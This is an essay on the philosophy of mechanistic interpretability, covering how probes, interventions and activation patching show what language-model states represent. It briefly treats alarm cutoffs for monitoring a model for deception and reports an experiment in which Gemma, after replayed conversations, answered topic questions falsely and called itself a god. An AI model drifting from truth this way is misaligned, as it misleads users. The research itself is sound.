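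Yetman quotes this complaint and responds with four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. Someone who mops up spilled milk with the map isn't exploiting its information about streets. Similarly, if disrupting a state that carries information about parts of speech only makes the model confuse dogs with horses, that effect doesn't show that the state represents parts of speech. Yetman's response answers Ramsey well because it requires a state's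 effect to make sense given the proposed content.

### Removing or altering the information

Harding turns this requirement into an experiment on the activation vector $h$ at some layer. Everything after that layer is the downstream system. To test whether the downstream system uses the information in $h$ about a property $Z$, a researcher reduces that information, leaves $h$ otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way.

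The difficulty is that nobody knows how the downstream system extracts information about $Z$. Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins, limited to those that are plausible models of what the downstream system could do. One might require them to be linear, for instance, or no larger than necessary. An intervention $a$ replaces $h$ with $a(h)$. It reduces the information about $Z$ if every such probe $g_Z$ becomes less certain,

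$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probe's prediction. It leaves the vector otherwise unchanged if, for every other property $Y$, the probes for $Y$ give nearly the same predictions as before:

$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0.$$

The second condition matters because one vector carries information about many properties. Harding imagines giving BERT, a language model from 2018, the sentence "The man with the children … at us" to complete. BERT correctly assigns "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher then removes information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and the difference disappears. This may be because BERT was using that information. But if the intervention also scrambled the information about sentence structure, the difference may have disappeared because nothing now indicates which noun is the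 subject.

The output also has to get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the model uses information about grammatical number, removing that information should move the probabilities towards 50% each. A change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" might also make the prediction worse, but the verb would still be singular, so the change would be no evidence that the model uses information about number.

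Real experiments only approximate these conditions. In iterative null space projection, researchers train a linear probe, remove from the vector everything that the probe relies on, and repeat with new probes until linear probes can no longer recover the property. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still recover it, and that the projections can disturb other properties. Since researchers cannot check every other property, Harding suggests checking those that appear in plausible explanations of the model's behaviour, and comparing the disturbance with that from random interventions of the same size.

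Researchers can also alter the information instead of removing it. They choose a label and change $h$ so that the probes' predictions move towards it, again leaving other properties alone. Yetman describes an experiment of roughly this kind on Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the model's activations. They then added a vector to the activations to flip a square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is more convincing than a drop in performance, because many kinds of damage would make the predicted moves worse but few would make them fit a different board.

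### Why error has to be possible

Harding's last criterion is that the state must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding's reason is that we want representations to explain failures as well as successes. A further reason is that if whatever triggered a state counted as its content, attributing content would add nothing to a list of triggers.

Suppose BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher can alter the activations so that the probes' predictions move towards "noun", leaving the rest unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this supports the explanation. If the activations had carried no information about parts of speech, BERT would have failed to represent the word's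 part of speech at all, rather than misrepresenting it.

Yetman rejects this criterion. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly will serve a driver who uses only the highways, so inaccuracy alone doesn't explain failure. That is true, but Harding's test already accounts for use, because it depends on whether correcting the state improves the output. The example does show that the test can miss errors, since correcting the side streets would make no difference until the driver needed one.

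### How large an effect is enough?

Harding's conditions set no minimum size for the changes. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 99% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. Lowering that probability to 98% raises the entropy to about 0.14 bits, which meets the condition for reducing information, although "singular" is still almost certain. If the network's output then hardly changes, that is little evidence about whether the network uses the information.

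Suppose a researcher removes all the information about grammatical number, and the probability of "is" falls from 99% to 90%. Whether that drop is enough to count as use depends on where we set the effect bar. Harding says that a larger drop is stronger evidence, and that where to draw the line depends on our wider explanatory interests. Harding gave the same answer about how much information is enough, so the use view still needs a threshold.

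The size of an effect can also be misleading. Removing a state that the network uses may have little effect if another part of the network compensates, just as a house struck by lightning during a grease fire would have burned down without the lightning. Yetman replies that researchers can run a network on the same input many times and test one state after another. To detect a backup, they may also have to remove several states at once. A large effect may only reflect an extreme intervention. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, Claude mentioned the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. Partly for this reason, Yetman thinks that the latent appears to meet all four conditions. Claude's behavior is good evidence that later layers can respond to the latent in a way that fits its proposed content, but weaker evidence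 about the latent's role at ordinary activations.

On the use view, a state's content depends mainly on the kind of effect it has and on when that effect is useful. Moving the effect bar therefore mostly changes whether the state counts as a representation at all, whereas moving the reliability bar on the informational view can change which property the state represents.

### Swapping states between inputs

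Researchers sometimes have the more detailed hypothesis that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task called hierarchical equality, versions of which psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, sets $B_2$ the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

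To test whether a network follows this algorithm, a researcher can use an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Suppose the base input is two squares followed by two circles, so both pairs match and the answer is "yes". In a second input, the source, the first pair is a square and a triangle, so $B_1 = 0$. The researcher runs the network on the source and copies the part of its internal state that is supposed to hold $B_1$. They then run the network on the base input, replacing the same part of its state with the copy. If the hypothesis is right, the network should behave as if $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 1$, and answer "no".

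Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. For $n$ pairs of base inputs $b_k$ and source inputs $s_k$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N(b_k \leftarrow s_k) = A(b_k \leftarrow s_k)\,\big],$$

where $N$ and $A$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. The score needs a baseline. If half of all pairs match, independently of one another, the algorithm predicts no change after half of the swaps. A network that performed the task perfectly would then score 50% even if the swapped part had no effect at all. Harding adds that swapping assumes that the source state represents its own input correctly, which is sometimes the very thing in question.

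The part that holds $B_1$ need not be a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no suitable set in a network trained on this task, but found the algorithm after rotating the activation space. More generally, researchers use an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to convert the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and use $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back. If the algorithm's variables and the corresponding parts of the network respond to interventions in the same way, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

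### Networks that nearly fit

Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except when the second pair is a certain square and a certain diamond. That pair puts the network into the state it normally enters for matching pairs, and the network gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues say it is natural to describe the network as misrepresenting the square and diamond as the same. But an algorithm that differs only in also setting $B_2$ to 1 for this pair fits the network perfectly. If that algorithm determines the content, the state correctly represents "matching, or this square and diamond", so the disjunction problem arises again.

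To call this case an error, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues give two possible reasons to prefer it. The larger system may tend to correct the wrong answer, which would make the equality algorithm an ideal that the network is pulled towards. Or the equality algorithm may be preferable because it is simpler, and simpler algorithms may be better for prediction. Both reasons depend on more than how well the algorithm fits the network's current behaviour.

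Other misfits need different descriptions. If the state for $B_2$ is right and a later layer mishandles it, the network has misused a correct representation. If the network handles shapes well but fails on pairs of arrows, Geiger and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the state represents sameness only within a limited domain. Applying a minimum IIA would therefore give the same verdict on two networks with an IIA of 98%, though they may deserve different verdicts if one's failures are isolated exceptions and the other's cover a whole class of inputs.

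### Unrestricted alignment maps

These results all depend on which alignment maps researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly speaking, the activations then identify the input, so a powerful enough map can compute $B_1$ itself, though the researcher attributes that computation to the network. After the swap, the map's inverse can supply whatever activations lead to the desired answer.

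Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One used indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on language models whose weights were still random. They also aligned the task with the smallest Pythia models, which can't perform it. In earlier work on hierarchical equality, the first layer had been easier to map to the proposed algorithms, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

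It should be easy to exclude networks that can't do the task. Under the definition Sutter and colleagues use, an algorithm can be an abstraction of a network only if the two give the same outputs when nobody intervenes. Checking this first would rule out the random models, but it wouldn't help researchers choose between two algorithms that both give the right answers, which is often their goal.

The main reply is that researchers must restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues say that allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but could miss information that a network encodes non-linearly. They call this a dilemma because, once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. Powerful probes raise a similar problem. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and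 its position in the vector's magnitude, which no linear map can separate. But they know of no pretrained large language model that has been shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly, so linear maps may miss little in language models.

Geiger and colleagues go further and accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map fits. They argue that most such claims explain very little. A good explanation should help predict a network's behaviour on new kinds of input, which it is unlikely to do unless the map picks out states that are native to how the network works. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and could then predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price, given in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, lay between two numbers.

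This is a better reason for restricting maps than a general preference for linear ones, because researchers can test it by fitting a map on one range of inputs and trying it on another. But the right restriction may depend on what researchers want to predict, and Geiger and colleagues expect it to vary between kinds of system and sets of tasks. Sutter and colleagues also found that as a language model trains, a simpler map is enough for a perfect fit. So even when some map is bound to succeed, researchers may learn something about the network from how simple a successful map can be.

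## The view that representing comes in degrees

The informational and use views both need a threshold, and neither gives much reason to put it in any particular place. One response is to drop the threshold. If a latent tracks the bridge fairly well and the network relies on it a little, a researcher can report both facts without deciding whether the latent represents the bridge. Neuroscientists often talk this way. Poldrack, in *The physics of representation*, describes them as inferring the degree to which a neuron represents something from how strongly it fires, with the strongest firing for stimuli close to the neuron's ideal one. The fusiform face area is named for its strong response to faces, but it also responds less strongly to other objects.

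People who call representation graded can mean quite different things, however, and some of those leave the bar where it was.

### Four readings of one activation

Suppose a latent seems related to sadness, and a researcher has rescaled its activation to run from 0 to 1. On one passage, the activation is 0.4.

This could mean that the state represents sadness to degree 0.4. On this partial reading, the relation between the state and the property itself comes in degrees, and the state is something like two-fifths of a representation of sadness.

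An activation of 0.4 could also mean that the passage is mildly sad. On this amount reading, the state fully represents a degree of the property. A thermometer reading 15°C represents the temperature just as fully as one reading 30°C. Likewise, an activation of 0 would represent the absence of sadness rather than failing to represent anything.

"Represents" may instead be vague, as "bald" is, and 0.4 may be a borderline case. Someone could accept this and still deny that anything can be two-fifths of a representation.

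Finally, 0.4 could be a level of confidence that the passage is sad. This reading is clearly right for an example Poldrack gives. When VGG19 processed a photograph of Poldrack's cat in a hat, it assigned a probability of 19% to "Siamese cat" and 10% to "bath towel". These percentages express the network's confidence in each label, not the degree to which it represented the animal as Siamese or as a towel.

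VGG19's outputs are probabilities by design, but a latent's activation is not. For an activation $a$ to be a calibrated level of confidence, it would have to satisfy

$$P(\text{sad} \mid a = x) = x$$

for every value $x$, so that 40% of the passages with an activation of 0.4 were sad. A researcher can always get calibrated figures by counting. In the invented bridge example, the three bands of positive activation correspond to probabilities of 5%, 58% and 98%. But those are the probabilities that the researcher should assign on seeing the activation. To credit the network with the same confidence, one would need evidence that later layers treat the activation that way, for instance by giving other clues more influence when it is middling.

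Like precision, calibration depends on the text. In the invented collection of travel writing, the probability for the weakest band would be 85%, up from 5% in ordinary text. An activation that expressed the right confidence for ordinary text would therefore express far too little for travel writing, unless the network adjusted for the difference.

A passage that is clearly but only mildly sad should produce a low activation if the latent represents how sad the passage is, and a high one if it represents confidence that the passage is sad. Existing experiments don't always separate these readings. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model sentences about taking various doses of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the model's activations shifted along an axis that correlates with people's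 ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant different emotions are. Williams takes this as evidence that the axis is ordered by intensity, which seems plausible, but a larger dose makes harm more likely as well as worse. A better test would vary the severity of the outcome while holding its probability fixed.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

The degrees discussed so far concern one state on one input. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) consider how well a type of state plays a role over many inputs. They propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model is belief-like, and a candidate can meet each standard more or less well.

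The first is accuracy. What a probe reads from the state should be mostly right about settled facts that the model ought to know. If the state encodes credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, Herrmann and Levinstein would measure accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule. One example, the Brier rule, pays $1-(1-x)^2$ for an announced credence of $x$ if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. Someone whose real credence is $p$ therefore expects

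$$1 - p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2,$$

which is highest when $x = p$, so honesty pays best.

Coherence requires beliefs to be roughly consistent, or credences to roughly obey the laws of probability. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result, and the same method of reading the state should work for logical combinations of sentences. Uniformity requires that method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state in the way appropriate to a belief when it produces its output.

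Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no standard is enough alone. In earlier work, they tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained for accuracy, and found that the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences were added. Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like "this is true" when sentences are negated or combined. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements can differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

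They set no overall cutoff. They say that, in general, the better a representation meets the standards, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. Since the standards have no common unit, this gives only a partial ranking. Suppose one candidate is 95% accurate but works only for geography, and another is 80% accurate on every subject. The first is better for checking a model's knowledge of capitals, and the second for checking its honesty on unfamiliar topics. The bar for high uniformity also depends on the tools available. If researchers could predict which layer to read for each kind of sentence, a representation spread over several layers might qualify as highly uniform.

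This is a sensible way to compare candidates, but a candidate can still fall too low on the scale to count. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that if nothing in a language model met the standards, attributing beliefs to it would be unhelpful, or much less helpful. They have replaced a sharp threshold with a rough one, which may be all the evidence allows.

The degree to which a state is belief-like is also different from the degree of belief it encodes. A state that works only for geography might encode near-certainty that Paris is in France, while a state that meets all four standards well might encode a credence of 0.4.

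### Detail, decoupling and precision

The claim that representing itself comes in degrees goes back at least to Clark and Toribio, who in 1994 described a continuum of "degrees and types of representationality". The continuum runs from processes that the environment drives directly to processes that run without external stimulation and depend entirely on internal representations. A process's place on it depends on how much computation it takes to turn sensory input into something the system can use.

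Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout (2022), in *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features*, make the more cautious claim that two "representational features" are graded. They explicitly do not argue that representing itself is graded. By "representational features" they mean characteristics of a representation, not components of a network.

Structural similarity, the extent to which relations within a representation match relations in what it represents, comes in degrees. A map becomes more detailed if it preserves more relations between cities, or if it marks their sizes with three shades instead of two. Detail is separate from accuracy. Predicting that a friend will order green jasmine tea is more detailed than predicting that she will order tea, but if she orders black tea with vanilla, only the vaguer prediction is right.

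The other characteristic is decoupling, or independence from current stimulation. Rutar and colleagues place the retina near the bottom of this scale, the primary visual cortex in the middle, and the default mode network, which is active in daydreaming and planning, near the top. They set this within predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to revise its predictions. The brain weights each error by its precision, an estimate of how reliable and important the error is. In a simplified form,

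$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + w \times (\text{input} - \text{prediction}),$$

where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. If the brain predicts a temperature of 20°C and the senses indicate 30°C, a weight of 0.9 gives an estimate of 29°C and a weight of 0.1 gives 21°C. A low weight thus decouples the estimate from the senses. Precision weighting is a kind of gain control, like turning a signal's volume up or down, and researchers often liken it to attention.

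The example also shows why precision is a poor measure of how much a state represents. The estimate of 21°C represents a temperature as fully as the estimate of 29°C does, but the two differ in how far the current input determined them. A state can therefore have complete, definite content even when some piece of evidence for it received little weight.

### From a cutoff to a state space

A single number may in any case be too simple a description. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, are mainly interested in distinctions that language models might use and humans have no concept for, but they also give a general way to relate on/off properties to richer ones. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of possible internal states at some point in a network. A representation comes with a readout $r$, which maps each internal state to a position in a second space,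 $\mathcal{R}$. An on/off property is what results from choosing a region $A$ of that space:

$$P_A = \{z \in \mathcal{Z} : r(z) \in A\}.$$

For the bridge latent, $\mathcal{R}$ is the range of possible activations. If $A$ contains every activation above 2, then $P_A$ is the property of being active at a cutoff of 2. Moving the cutoff to 5 selects a different region but doesn't change the representation. Only a small share of the possible regions are defined by a cutoff. A readout with ten levels has 1,024 regions, but only 11 of them (counting the empty one) consist of all the levels above some cutoff.

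$\mathcal{R}$ need not be a scale. Pierucci and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use this circle in calendar arithmetic. A position on the circle indicates which day it is, and Tuesday's position is no more a representation than Friday's.

This proposal generalises the amount reading and makes the activation cutoff look like a convenience for whoever is describing the network. That fits the earlier calculation, where the bridge latent's separate activation bands carried more information than any on/off split. But the proposal leaves the other two bars in place. On Pierucci and colleagues' definition, a structure represents a distinction only if it tracks some regularity systematically and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation or outputs. A structure can do both more or less well, so someone still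 has to set a minimum for each.

### How wrong can a partial representation be?

Error is clearly defined on both the amount and confidence readings. If the earlier activation of 0.4 represents an amount, it is too high by 0.4 when the passage is not sad at all and too low by 0.6 when the passage is as sad as possible. If it represents a confidence, it is not exactly false in either case, but it receives a Brier penalty of 0.16 in the first and 0.36 in the second. Systematic error then shows up as poor calibration over many passages.

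The partial reading is harder to apply. If the passage isn't sad, the state might be two-fifths of a mistake, or it might be completely mistaken but only two-fifths of a representation. If the passage is extremely sad, the state seems not to be wrong at all, however faint it is, because it partly represents something true. A defender could adopt a rule for scoring these cases, but the idea of partial representation gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

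Degrees that describe a state over many inputs have a different problem. Geiger and colleagues note that the theory of causal abstraction extends to approximate cases, so one could say that a network implements an algorithm to the degree that the algorithm fits. But this doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because for the network that misjudges one square and diamond, "matching, or this square and diamond" still scores slightly higher than "matching".

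A defender can reply that the state represents both contents, each to its own degree, so there is no need to choose between them. This is consistent, but an engineer who wants to know whether the network made a mistake on that pair would learn only that it did according to one content and didn't according to another that fits slightly better. Counting simplicity in favour of a content, as Geiger and colleagues suggest, gives the more natural answer. But the degree would then measure simplicity as well as fit, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give simplicity.

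### Does the degree explain anything?

If a probe recovers a property with 80% accuracy, a researcher could say that the state represents the property to degree 0.8. But citing that degree to explain the probe's accuracy would be circular. The degree is useful only if it helps predict something that wasn't used to calculate it.

There is some evidence that degrees can do this. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices across prompts that ask for an action, such as placing a bet, when a probability is above a stated level. The prompts vary both the level and how the action is framed. A single underlying degree of belief, combined with a separately estimated decision threshold for each framing, could explain how choices varied across the framings. A quantity that accounts for several kinds of choice in this way explains more than a score on any one of them. The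 strongest of three models examined closely came nearest to the instructed thresholds, while less capable models often needed a higher probability before they would "bet". The paper concludes that even the weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

The evidence for amounts of pleasure is weaker. Williams reports that Ren and colleagues asked models to rate how happy an interaction had made them and, separately, which of two interactions had made them happier. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, and they agreed more in more capable models. They seem to have something in common, but Williams points out that it could be a preference or a judgement of value rather than anything like pleasure.

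Rutar and colleagues argue that behaviour depends on the brain regulating the degrees they describe. People can normally watch an action without copying it, which on their account requires low precision for certain errors about the body's own movement. If that precision were accidentally high, watching would turn into involuntary imitation. They admit there is little evidence yet about how the brain regulates detail, and suggest simulations comparing agents whose degrees can change with agents whose degrees are fixed. They also allow that the degrees might provide the whole explanation even if the states were not genuine representations. So their examples support measuring detail and decoupling, but give little support to a further quantity called the degree of representing.

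### Thresholds for action and belief

Someone who monitors a model for deception eventually has to raise an alarm or not, and that takes a cutoff. Defenders can reasonably say that this cutoff belongs to the action and not to the content. If a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $m$, raising the alarm is worthwhile when the probability of deception $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

An engineer who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability is above 5%, and one who thinks they are equally bad should wait until it is above 50%, even if the two agree completely about what the latent represents. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) similarly suggests that the probability at which it is reasonable to accept a statement depends on what is at stake. The reply works best on the confidence reading, because a raw activation of 0.4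 must be converted to a probability before it can be used in this formula. The network itself need not set a cutoff, since later layers can respond to small differences in activation.

Philosophers have tried to derive yes-or-no beliefs from degrees of belief. The Lockean thesis, which *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) credits to Foley, is that it is rational to believe a statement if its probability is above some threshold. The best-known difficulty is Kyburg's lottery paradox. In the version in *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013), one of 100 tickets wins. Each ticket has a 99% probability of losing, so with a threshold of 95%, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

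Dretske insisted on certainty partly to avoid this difficulty with conjunctions, which also arises for features. A network could represent a bridge and represent fog, each above the cutoff, without representing the two together. The problem grows with the number of features. If a researcher lists 20 properties of a passage, and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole list is correct is about 36%.

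One reply is to give up the principle that anyone who accepts two statements must accept their conjunction. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* argues that a person asked about one lottery ticket can simply answer that it will lose, but a person asked about two together should say that they don't know and give the probability. That seems right for a list of features, since each item can be reliable even if the list as a whole is not.

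Another option is to measure how well a belief holds up given other statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the stability of a belief $q$ as the share of other statements $x$, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, for which $P(q \mid x)$ is at or above a threshold $t$. A belief that meets the threshold for 90 of 100 such statements has a stability of 0.9. The measure is graded but depends on a cutoff, so a belief's stability can change when $t$ does. The paper sets $t$ to the lowest probability of truth in the model's own results among the statements classed as beliefs.

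A defender of the graded view can reply that we should keep the probabilities and never convert them into verdicts. The lottery then causes no trouble, because each ticket can have a 99% probability of losing while the probability that they all lose is 0. But this reply requires real credences, which are hard to find in a language model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's probabilities concern the next token and not the strength of a belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) examines the simplest way to get credences from these probabilities, which is to take the model's credence in a claim to be the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true. However, some of the probability always goes to irrelevant tokens. If "Yes" gets 0.4, "No" gets 0.1 and everything else gets the rest, the credence is 0.4 by this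 method but 0.8 if only the two answers are counted.

If a state represents the bridge to degree 0.8 and fog to degree 0.8, it might represent a foggy bridge to degree 0.8, 0.64, or something else. Probability theory at least limits the answer for credences, but partial representation has no comparable rule. Amounts don't need one, because a passage can be very sad and very angry at once. Anyone who thinks that representing itself comes in degrees still has to say how those degrees combine.

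## The view that content is relative to a context

On the fourth view, a feature $f$ represents a property $P$ only relative to a context $C$, which may be a task, a range of inputs, a reader that extracts information from the feature, or a point in a conversation. Without a context, "feature $f$ represents property $P$" is neither true nor false, just as "the shop is on the left" is incomplete until someone says which way the speaker is facing. Two claims can therefore assign different contents to the same feature and both be true if they name different contexts.

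A relativist says that the same activation of the same feature could have one content in one context and a different content, or none, in another. This is a stronger claim than that a feature's activation depends on context. The bridge latent is active in only some passages, as we should expect if it always represents the bridge.

### Tasks, readers and goals

Harding defines a task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, and accepts that representation, on this account, is relative to the task. The inputs fix the probabilities in the Information criterion, and they differ between tasks such as classifying sentiment and completing code. A latent that separates praise from complaint could carry a lot of information when the model classifies sentiment and almost none when it completes code. The measure of output quality affects the test for use, because removing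 a state may make an output a bad translation without making it a bad summary.

Stipulating a task also lets Harding avoid the dispute over whether a language model's states have any meaning apart from human interpretation. Someone who thinks that training permanently fixes a state's content could run the same tests and treat the training task as the relevant one.

Since a single activation vector has no mutual information with anything, Harding compares it to a message, which is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. Harding measures this with the entropy of a probe's prediction, as in the test for use. Lower entropy means that the vector carries more information relative to that probe. If one probe gives "noun" a probability of 99% on a certain vector, and another gives "noun" and "verb" 50% each, the vector is highly informative relative to the first probe and uninformative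 relative to the second. The measure ignores whether the prediction is right, so a vector gets the highest possible score relative to a probe that is certain and wrong.

However, a network's later layers decode the vectors that its earlier layers produce, so most other decoders are irrelevant to what a vector represents for the network. Relativity to a decoder matters more when an engineer adds an external monitor that also decodes the vector.

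Goals can change too. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for food, but Baker and colleagues point out that it becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a good place to climb out. If representing requires useful information, a state in the rat's brain could become a representation of texture just because the rat gave up on the food. Baker and colleagues allow long-term goals to count as well as current ones, which makes this less odd. But that doesn't help much with a language model. It takes on a new goal with nearly every prompt, and its long-term goal of predicting text or helping users is so broad that almost any information about the text could be useful.

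### A fixed cutoff in a new setting

The simplest way for a context to change a verdict is to change how common the property is. The bridge latent's precision rose in travel writing, where the bridge comes up often, and it falls where the bridge is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that have the property, $r$ the feature's recall, and $a$ the share of the other tokens on which it is active. Then

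$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}.$$

At an activation cutoff of 2, the invented bridge latent had a recall of 70% and was active on 300 of the 999,000 tokens that didn't concern the bridge, so $a$ is about 0.03%. Suppose an engineer uses it on text where the bridge comes up a tenth as often, in 100 tokens per million. The latent is now active on 70 of those tokens and still on about 300 others, so its precision is 70/370, or 19%.

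| Activation above | Precision when 1 token in 1,000 concerns the bridge | Precision when 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 70% | 19% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% |

Anyone who requires a precision of 50% at a cutoff of 2 will say that the latent represents the bridge in the first text and not in the second. Raising the cutoff to 5 restores the precision but lowers recall.

A relativist can accept both verdicts, but a better explanation is that precision is a poor guide to content, since the latent's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both texts. Those two figures are enough to calculate its precision at any other base rate. At either base rate, the latent is over 2,000 times as likely to exceed 2 on a bridge token as on any other token. A feature whose ordering reversed in a new context would be much harder to reconcile with a fixed content.

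### Truth directions that reverse

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report such reversals. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. They collected yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", gave the model each question with both possible answers, and recorded its activations as it processed the "Yes" or "No". A linear classifier trained on these activations to pick out the factual answers supplied a "factuality" direction. If $\varphi(q,a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the factual answer and $a^-$ the other one, then

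$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\varphi(q_i, a_i^+) - \varphi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher on the whole, and a negative margin means that false ones do.

In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. The separation shrank after this instruction and reversed after a couple of examples. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed. The researchers suspected that their factuality direction had tracked whichever answer the model treated as appropriate. They therefore trained a new classifier on examples from both opposite day and an empty context, so that its direction would pick out factual answers in both.

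They then replayed two conversations that other models or people had written, as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, which came from earlier published research, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for general factual questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative in both cases. The share of questions the model answered correctly changed along with the margins.

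| Questions about | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Gemma's own replies to nearly the same questions about consciousness had a similar effect, so the reversal didn't depend on who had written the conversation. When two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved the margin, and a story about a language model becoming conscious moved it only somewhat more. When Lampinen and colleagues added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised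 its earlier answers, the margin on chakras partly recovered but did not become positive.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight at best in the 4-billion one. Another model, Qwen3 14B, also reversed on opposite day, but the team couldn't test it on the consciousness questions because it got only 52.2% of them right to begin with. So the evidence for reversal over a longer conversation comes from one family of models and a few conversations.

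Steering gave mixed results. For this experiment, the team used a direction from the token just before the answer, which predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". Pushing the activations along this direction made "Yes" more likely in an empty context but "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as in the empty context.

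### What had changed?

The reversals support relativism about content only if the direction's content changed, so that a high score no longer meant "true". There are two other possible explanations. The direction may still have represented truth while the model's assessment of claims about chakras changed, or it may never have represented truth and may instead have tracked something that usually coincides with it.

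If the content changed, later layers should respond differently to the same activation. The steering result after the chakras conversation fits this prediction, but the team steered with a different direction from the one whose scores had reversed. Factual answers to the general questions kept scoring higher in the same conversations, which is evidence against a wholesale change of content. A relativist could reply that content is also relative to the topic, but without independent evidence this would only redescribe the result.

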